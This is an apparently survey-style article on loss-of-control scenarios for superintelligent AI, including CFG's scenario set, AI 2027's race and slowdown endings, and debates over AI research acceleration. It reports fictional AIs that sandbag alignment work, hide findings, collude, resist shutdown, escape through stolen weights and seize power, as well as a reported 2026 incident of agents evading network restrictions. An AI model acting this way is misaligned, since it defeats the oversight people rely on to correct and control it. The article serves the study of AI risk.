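# Scenarios of uncontrolled superintelligence, and the containment and coordination strategies proposed against them

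## What loss of control means and how it is modelled

In the study of artificial intelligence, loss of control is the possibility that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's direction, and that people can regain control only through enormous effort or sacrifice, if at all. The concern is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that far surpassed the best chemists at chemistry, the best diplomats at negotiation, and the best experts in most other fields would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. Some researchers have written detailed scenarios of how a superintelligent system might escape human control, and others have proposed ways to contain it or to coordinate the companies and states that would build it.

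Worry about losing control of machines is about as old as computing. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good set out a version that later writers still start from. Good argued that a machine able to surpass any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examined that condition at book length and popularised much of the vocabulary researchers now use.

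Nobody has built a superintelligence as of December 2026, but AI is quickly getting closer to it. Much of the recent progress is in agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by acting on computers or the world. In February, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide, reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The strongest agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that develop it. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to UN News (2026). Between May and July, agents being tested at OpenAI got around their network restrictions and compromised parts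 of another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats that incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far.

### Misalignment, takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that conflict with those of its developers, its users or society. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same spot during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its training scores could not have revealed that it had learned to reach the spot rather than the coin, because both behaviours had always earned the same reward. Misalignment can also come from a badly chosen training target.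 In another experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. It may be slow, say fifteen years of steady gains, or fast. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, calls a takeoff discontinuous if a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to having superintelligence in less than a month.

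A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. CFG's working test is whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by greatly improving missile defence or by hacking military sites. A state with this ability could threaten its rivals without fearing nuclear retaliation. A company or an AI system might also hold such an advantage.

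### Definitions of loss of control

By the definition that Bengio and colleagues (2026) use, people have lost control when nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system that is still running, and getting control back would be extremely costly or impossible. The condition about recovery excludes an agent that runs out of control on a company's servers over a weekend until an engineer switches it off on Monday, because the engineer regained control easily. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records the condition in the 2025 edition as "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 wording also covers cases where a clear path exists but would be ruinous, such as when the only way to stop a system is to shut down most of the world's data centres.

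Other official definitions are broader. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and doesn't require the loss to be lasting or hard to reverse. The UN panel similarly defines it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Under these definitions the agents at OpenAI were arguably out of control for a while, though they were not under the definition used by Bengio and colleagues. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether humans have "already lost control" of an AI.

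*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow definition for emergency planning, arguing that catastrophic cases need different and more urgent treatment than ordinary failures. It also cautions that "impossible to regain control" does not have to mean extinction, since people could live on but be permanently marginal. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, raise the more basic objection that writers who warn of losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control of their food supply, for example, through AI far below superintelligence, and without any AI gaining control of anything. The objection is fair, but the definition is so broad that a superintelligence and a failing logistics system become cases of the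 same thing.

The narrow definition leaves open whether loss of control is active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight, for example by disabling a monitor or hiding what they are doing. Passive loss of control can happen without such behaviour, when institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do and because the results are good, until the decisions are too complex for anyone to check or reverse. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to the active kind, and most superintelligence scenarios also involve that kind. The main exception is gradual disempowerment, in which no AI system escapes.

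Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues cite some who regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, and others who hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree because they have different expectations about what future AI can do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. The UN panel, writing after the events of the summer, still declined to estimate a probability or a date.

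### Wanting, being able and being stopped

Arguments about escape often mix three questions that need different evidence: whether a system would want to escape, whether it could, and whether anyone could then stop it.

"Want" here means a propensity, or a tendency to behave in certain ways, and implies nothing about consciousness. Misalignment is the usual reason for expecting a harmful propensity, but a person could also instruct a system to evade control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free. A system's ability to escape depends on capabilities such as planning over long periods, deceiving its overseers, recognising when it is being tested, and copying itself to new machines. Stopping it depends mostly on people, because somebody has to notice, have the authority to act, and know where all the copies are running.

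One laboratory result shows how easily the three questions can be confused. When given the chance, a model copied what the test presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. This is some evidence about propensity, but none about the third question. It is weak evidence about capability, because the researchers had supplied the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues report separate tests in which models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers.

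In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 19 such studies against eight properties that threat models treat as ingredients of an escape. They checked whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The two available studies on autonomous replication had conflicting results, and the evidence on situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was negative on balance. No study scored well on carrying over to real use. They suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will,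 because no responsible researcher would run the experiment in the open. The systems reviewed also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

The OpenAI incident has already produced a dispute of this kind. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chair Yoshua Bengio lists three conditions that were present together that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that corporate oversight failed and that the panel misrepresented this as a technical mystery. The two accounts stress different conditions and could both be right.

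Separating the questions also shows where a remedy can work. An AI system that reliably pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, as Uuk and colleagues point out, but good enough safeguards might also control a system whose aims are wrong. Containment, which covers any measure that limits what a system can reach or do regardless of its aims, depends on that possibility.

### Four ways of modelling it

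No superintelligence exists to observe, so researchers model loss of control instead. The most common model is the written scenario, a dated story of who builds what and what happens next. *AI 2027*, a well-known example, describes a race between developers whose AI does the research. Writing a scenario requires specifying how an AI takes over, including which systems acquire which resources and who fails to react. Readers can then dispute any step, but a scenario cannot show how likely its ending is.

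Each detail added to a story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, yet a detailed story feels more likely because the reader can picture it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect on professional forecasters in 1982. Some forecasters judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. They gave a higher figure than others gave for the break alone, even though the break alone must be at least as likely because it includes every case with an invasion. A sceptic can just as easily make the opposite mistake and reject every takeover story because one contains a silly detail.

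Probability chains are meant to discipline both reactions. The modeller splits the outcome into premises that must all hold and puts a figure on each. Suppose the premises are that

1. developers build superintelligence by some date,
2. it is misaligned,
3. it tries to escape,
4. it gets out,
5. nobody stops it in time.

If each of five conditions has an 80% chance of holding given that all the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is less likely than not.

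The condition "given that all the earlier ones hold" matters because if 80% is instead the chance of each premise taken alone, the five figures hardly constrain the chance that all five hold. It could be anywhere from zero, if each premise fails in a different 20% of cases, to 80%, if they all fail in the same 20%. In real forecasts, the premises tend to hold or fail together. For example, if AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each premise has a 95% chance of holding in the fast case and 65% in the slow one, each premise still averages 80%, but the chance of all five is about 44%. Multiplying the averages would give 33%, and the error grows with the number of premises.

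Chains are also sensitive to small changes of opinion. At 90% per premise the final probability is 59%, and at 70% it is 17%. A modeller can unintentionally lower the result by splitting the same scenario into more steps, or by leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Chains are useful for locating disagreements, because two people who reach 5% and 50% can compare their figures line by line and find the premise on which they differ.

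Game-theoretic models describe incentives rather than a sequence of events. The modeller specifies the players, their options and what each player gains from every combination of choices, then works out what they will do if each pursues its own interest. This can show how developers who would all prefer to go slowly may race anyway, because each fears being the only one to slow down, and which changes to the payoffs would stop them. However, the analysis cannot establish that the payoffs are realistic, and a model with two identical, well-informed companies may miss whatever makes real companies behave as they do.

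In exercises with human players, participants play company heads, presidents and sometimes the AI itself, and respond to events that a facilitator announces. These games reveal problems that someone writing a scenario alone overlooks, such as an order that nobody has the authority to give, or two governments that read the same signal in opposite ways. They are poor at estimating how often an outcome would occur, because groups play few rounds and know that nobody will die. They also can't show moves that only a superintelligence would think of, because a person chooses its moves.

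### A structured set of scenarios

One way to address the weakness of single stories is to build several systematically. CFG's *The future of AI*, which covers material up to April 2025, presents five scenarios that differ in speed (whether AI that automates research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off) and concentration (whether one actor dominates development or several compete). Each scenario has two possible endings.

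| Scenario | What happens | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and stays useful but narrow | A bright winter | Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies deploy capable agents and tighten their hold on the market | The agent economy | Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Incidents push states into joint control of AI | Licensed utopia | Unstable pause |
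| Arms race | The US and China treat AI as a security asset | Hot war | Multipolar world |
| Take-off | AI improves itself beyond human oversight | The cognitive revolution | Loss of control |

The procedure behind the two variables began with 25 factors, from which CFG kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 combinations of answers. CFG's researchers discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they excluded an arms race without automated AI research because they thought governments were unlikely to treat AI as a top security priority without such automation. They then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types and revised the stories with a panel of 20 experts.

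The method's chief merit is that it makes an author's choices visible, and some of those choices are debatable. CFG left out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Because CFG filtered its scenarios for relevance to policy, the fact that one ending in ten is called "Loss of control" does not imply a 10% chance of that outcome. CFG considered assigning likelihoods and decided against it. CFG is also less rigorous with quantities than with procedure. The Take-off story assumes that training compute (the computing power used to make a model) grows more than fivefold a year, while the methodology assumes growth of 3.5-fold a year that later slows.

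The two Take-off scenarios are still instructive because they share one history up to early 2030 and look the same from the outside that year. By then AI systems run entire organisations and humans approve their recommendations. In "The cognitive revolution", the systems largely act in line with human welfare, and people grow rich but feel they are no longer in control, which comes close to passive loss of control. In "Loss of control", the systems had only appeared aligned.

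### Five questions for comparing scenarios

Scenarios differ in too many details to compare as wholes. Asking five questions about each one identifies the differences that determine whether a given safeguard would help. CFG's "Loss of control" ending serves as an example.

The faster AI improves, the less time there is to notice and respond. In CFG's story, the two leading developers have almost fully automated their research by mid-2028, and openly superintelligent agents are on sale within about a year, so a treaty that took three years to negotiate would arrive too late.

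CFG's AI systems have many different goals, all at odds with human ones to some degree, but a few of the systems retain some empathy for people, so part of the Earth survives as a comfortable reserve. A system that pursued a single goal and was indifferent to people would have no reason to leave such a reserve.

The number of AIs and developers matters because rivals might check one another, but in this scenario the misaligned systems collude. They bargain in secret, avoid open conflict because it risks mutual destruction, and agree to build a joint successor whose aims are a weighted compromise among their own. Anyone who hopes that competing AIs will keep each other honest has to explain why they would not collude in the same way.

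In this scenario, a small team at the leading company grows uneasy in late 2027 because its models seem too perfect, but executives dismiss the concern. A bioterrorist attack in 2029, which authorities narrowly contain, alarms the public about misuse by humans rather than loss of control. Plans that wait for a clear warning before acting would fail here.

The last question is what physical means the AI needs to take over. The AI systems in CFG's scenario wait until factories produce tens of thousands of humanoid robots a month, then seize power in early 2032 with bird-sized drones that kill dozens of leaders within a day. If a takeover depends on robots, people have years to intervene by restricting the factories, far longer than they would have if the AI needed only to hack computers and persuade humans.

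## AI 2027: a race between developers whose AI does the research

In April 2025 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. They aimed to predict accurately, so they put dates and quantities on almost everything. They wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter forecast in 2021 that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and American export controls on AI chips.

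The title "AI 2027" misleads many readers. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match human ability in every area, but their median estimates were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent because the years after 2027 can together be more likely than 2027 and the years before it.

### Agents that build better agents

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its American competitors and a Chinese company, DeepCent, trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research, because a developer that automates its research sooner will pull ahead of the others. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be with human researchers alone. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. Its training never finishes, because OpenBrain updates it every day on data the previous day's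 version produced. The safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped, though the tests don't show whether it would try.

China steals Agent-2 in February. Attackers use an insider's credentials to copy the model's weights in under two hours, taking about 4% of the file from each of roughly 25 servers. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power into a single complex cut off from outside networks. From then on, whenever someone at OpenBrain argues for caution, others reply that DeepCent is right behind.

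In March, Agent-3 brings two changes. The first is that the model can reason in long strings of numbers, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese", instead of written English. These carry far more information per step, but people can no longer follow the model's reasoning by reading it. The second is a training loop in which OpenBrain uses a lot of computation to get good answers from the current model, by letting it think for longer or running many copies, and then trains a new model to reach the same answers with less computation. Repeating the loop produces an AI that codes better than any person.

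OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI, because experiments still need computing power and coding is only part of research. By June the copies do more of the other research work, and progress is ten times faster than it would be without AI. The AIs make a week's progress each night while the human researchers sleep.

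In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

### A warning and a vote

Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it. Most of the training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and a small part rewarded honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-3 had the same flaw and flattered its overseers, but unlike Agent-4, it wasn't working against them. Agent-4 does most of its assigned work well, but it deliberately underperforms on the alignment research that might expose it and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. It has no reason to break out of its data centre, since OpenBrain will trust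 it with more and more anyway.

The safety team finds suggestive evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. Adding random noise to its internal workings improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do badly. Probes for patterns associated with deception keep firing, but such probes also give false alarms. When the team tested its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned, the methods could not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. The evidence supports the conclusion that Agent-4 could be deceiving everyone, but doesn't show that it is.

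A whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October. The public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Some researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind. The company's chief executive proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with extra safety training and better monitoring.

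At this point Kokotajlo and colleagues split the story in two. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one version and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Its members see the same evidence in both, so the endings differ because two people vote differently. Fear of losing to China and the promise of a quick fix lead the committee to carry on, while public pressure and the members' own fears push it towards slowing down.

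### The race and the slowdown

In the race ending, the fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. From November, Agent-5 wins influence by ordinary means such as useful advice, good lobbying and steady reassuring evidence. AI 2027 deliberately gives it no power to hypnotise people, and suggests that the plot would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skills of a typical corporate lobbyist. It describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

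The US and China each put their AI in charge of a military build-up, and by the end of 2028 new factories make a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty centred on a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is officially meant to serve both countries, but it actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of further expansion, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons that spread undetected until a chemical spray triggers them.

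In the slowdown ending, the committee first locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, so that they have to message one another in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions. The versions can't coordinate their answers and contradict one another, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 had worked out how to read the internals of AI systems and had hidden the results. OpenBrain now has the evidence to shut Agent-4 down, which the cautious members had wanted before the vote but which could be obtained only by slowing down.

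OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Researchers use it to develop better training methods, and a chain of successors leads to an aligned superintelligence in April 2028. OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and recovers it only because the president forces its American rivals to sell it most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

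People survive in this version, but a committee of perhaps ten to twenty people controls the most powerful technology in history, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether they give up that power. It also says that this ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions and is not a recommendation. Its authors published their recommendation, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It calls for a verified slowdown agreed between the US and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

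An obvious weakness of the slowdown ending is that an AI this capable, with day-to-day control of the company's cybersecurity, does nothing when a committee locks its memory. It could be superb at research and mediocre at office politics, but the race ending depends on Agent-5 being brilliant at office politics only a month later.

### The multiplier

The dates in AI 2027 come from a quantitative model that forecasts when AI will automate coding and how fast AI will progress afterwards. The second forecast relies on an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The figure includes time spent waiting for experiments to run.

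Kokotajlo and colleagues attach a multiplier to each milestone. The dates are those of the race ending.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
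| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long it would take to get there from the previous one if only humans worked on the software, then shortening that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. If humans alone would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, a constant AI speedup multiplier of 4 would cut that to 12 months. But the multiplier rises as the AI improves. If the first half of the work gets a multiplier of 4 and the second half gets 25, the total is 24/4 + 24/25, or about seven months. If humans alone would need eight years, the same calculation would give about 14 months.

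The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates is about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 in June 2027 speeds up total progress only about fivefold. Improvements in algorithms also have limits. If human researchers would have run out of ways to make a certain kind of model cheaper after five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would run out in 18 to 37 days.

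AI 2027 acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about the pace of progress. It says the progress it places in 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, so it might take ten weeks or five years.

### Arguments over the timeline model

The first part of the model, which forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, drew the sharpest technical criticism. It relied on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about the longest coding tasks AI can complete. METR measures these tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and calls this length the AI's time horizon. The time horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since.

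In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It criticized a version of the forecast in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, in total. The horizon would then be infinite, even if it had started at one second. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on how good AI is today. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past measurements badly, and that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not come from their model.

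Some of this criticism clearly had an effect. A July 2025 revision of the forecast moved the median back by a year and a half, and the graph was later replaced because its curve had been generated incorrectly. The forecast kept the idea of accelerating doublings, on the grounds that an AI able to do any coding job a person can do has no finite horizon, so the trend has to bend upwards somewhere. This is a good reason to expect a bend, but not enough to predict when it will come.

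FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original timeline work, disagreed in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 – Not So Fast* (2025). Its forecasters expected the superhuman coder around 2033. They thought AI would take longer to progress from benchmark tasks to large, real codebases where nobody supplies feedback, and that profitable products might distract companies from automating research. The AI 2027 team replied that the disagreement is smaller than the medians suggest, since all the forecasters, including FutureSearch's, had 2027 among the most likely years.

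Around the end of 2025 the group, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced the old forecast with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model still depended on judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

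By August the group agreed with much of the criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simple version assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The time remaining is

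5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

This is much easier to dispute than an infinite time horizon, but the forecast date depends on the uplift from AI, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and using that instead of 2 brings the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 delays the date to spring 2030.

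### How the predictions have held up

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). By the main measure, quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. The group raised this figure to about 75% in July and put it at 70–90% by August.

Individual results varied a lot around the average. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on a popular software engineering benchmark by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. The race was much closer than in the scenario, with the top American companies perhaps zero to two months apart. AI also sped up research less than forecast, mainly because AI 2027 overestimated how much it was helping at the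 start.

A score of 65% is respectable for a forecast this specific, though the authors graded the predictions themselves, and 7 of the 15 they graded were about computing power. The predictions for 2025 also mostly extended existing trends. They tested the part of the scenario that the authors considered best grounded, and provide little evidence about whether automated research would take off in 2027.

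The group's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030, with a 10% chance that it arrives after 2070. On 10 November 2026 the group published a much more alarming update.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

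METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) caused the alarm. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

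The central measurement comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on the assessment, puts the recent growth in Anthropic's score at 1.9 times its former pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Earlier measurements may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real.

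Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR also saw no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That conclusion, if right, matters more than the headline figure, and the redacted pages would be especially useful for checking it.

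Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone now makes overall progress 1.7 times faster (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would have a smaller effect, because overall progress also depends on computing power, which more productive employees do not increase. On this measure, the estimate puts the real world about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

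The evidence for 2027 is mixed in quality. The group got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 by extending recent trends linearly or exponentially. The AI Futures Model gave February 2027, but only after the group discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Since the model was so far off, its later forecasts may also be wrong, and the group says it has not worked out where the error came from.

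Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. It attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

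These statements don't quite contradict each other. AI could be doing a lot of the research while progress stays on trend if each improvement is getting harder to find and AI's help offsets the added difficulty. DeepMind may also be behind Anthropic in automating its work, which would fit the lower figure for all developers. The October report deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes newer numbers, because it contains a measurement, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining recent gains.

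Large gains in coding can coexist with modest gains in research. METR (2026) estimated how much total output would rise if Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code. If coding used to take half their time, a standard economic model gives an increase by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Self-reports of AI's benefits are even less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, and METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even that.

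Capabilities can also accelerate without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that more productive researchers were the reason Anthropic's Mythos model was above trend. The model's price suggested it was about five times larger than its predecessor, which could account for much of the jump.

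AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic meaningfully. A reasonable central guess is that AI has sped it up by a factor of 1.7, but this relies on an uncertain measurement and a guess about its cause. Better measurements may not arrive in time to help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

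### Several superhuman AIs at once

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which changes the original story by giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it and making Agent-4 resist shutdown. In this version, having several developers makes it easier to expose a misaligned AI but also gives that AI more places to escape to. Agent-4 expects its overseers to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, and that copy forms an alliance with the misaligned AI that already runs most of DeepCent. A rival company's more trustworthy model examines Agent-4, the government judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then the stolen copy has boosted DeepCent's research, and it copies itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers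 around the world before DeepCent freezes it too.

### What the scenario depends on

Events in *AI 2027* move much faster than in the CFG scenario of the previous section. AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. People can probably no longer regain control about three months after the safety team's memo, which is too little time to negotiate a treaty from scratch or pass a law.

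Agent-4's aims are a mix of drives left over from training, including drives to keep doing research and to gain influence. It has no particular hatred of people but almost no concern for them, so they live well only until the AIs need the land. By 2028 there are two superintelligences, one American and one Chinese, and they settle their differences in a way that harms humanity.

Unlike in CFG's story, the warning here is public and broadly correct. It fails because it is ambiguous, and because the people who have to act on it believe a competitor won't wait. A safeguard agreed beforehand would help if it included a rule for what happens when the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive.

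The AI can't do without people until it has enough robots, which takes until at least the end of 2028. It gains control a year earlier, without needing the robots, through good advice and access to decision-makers. Restricting robot factories would still work in principle, but the officials who would have to order the restrictions are taking advice from Agent-5.

The weakest assumption is that the multiplier keeps climbing. Between August and December 2027, it is at least 25 for three months and at least 250 for one, producing at least 325 months, or 27 years, of algorithmic progress at the old human rate. This requires that so many improvements exist and that AI can find them while computing power for experiments grows no faster than usual. Nobody has observed a multiplier anywhere near that range, and a real speed-up of 1.7 is poor evidence about one of 250. If the multiplier stayed at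 10, the same progress would take more than two and a half years, and the committee could test Agent-4 properly long before Agent-5 existed.

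## The Sable scenario: one system escapes and takes over

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. MIRI originally aimed to build a superintelligence, according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's critical review of the book, but it now argues that nobody should. Three chapters of the book illustrate its claim with a story about an AI called Sable. In *AI 2027*, a committee votes on whether to stop a dangerous system, but in the Sable story nobody realises that there is a decision to make.

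### From a set of maths problems to a takeover

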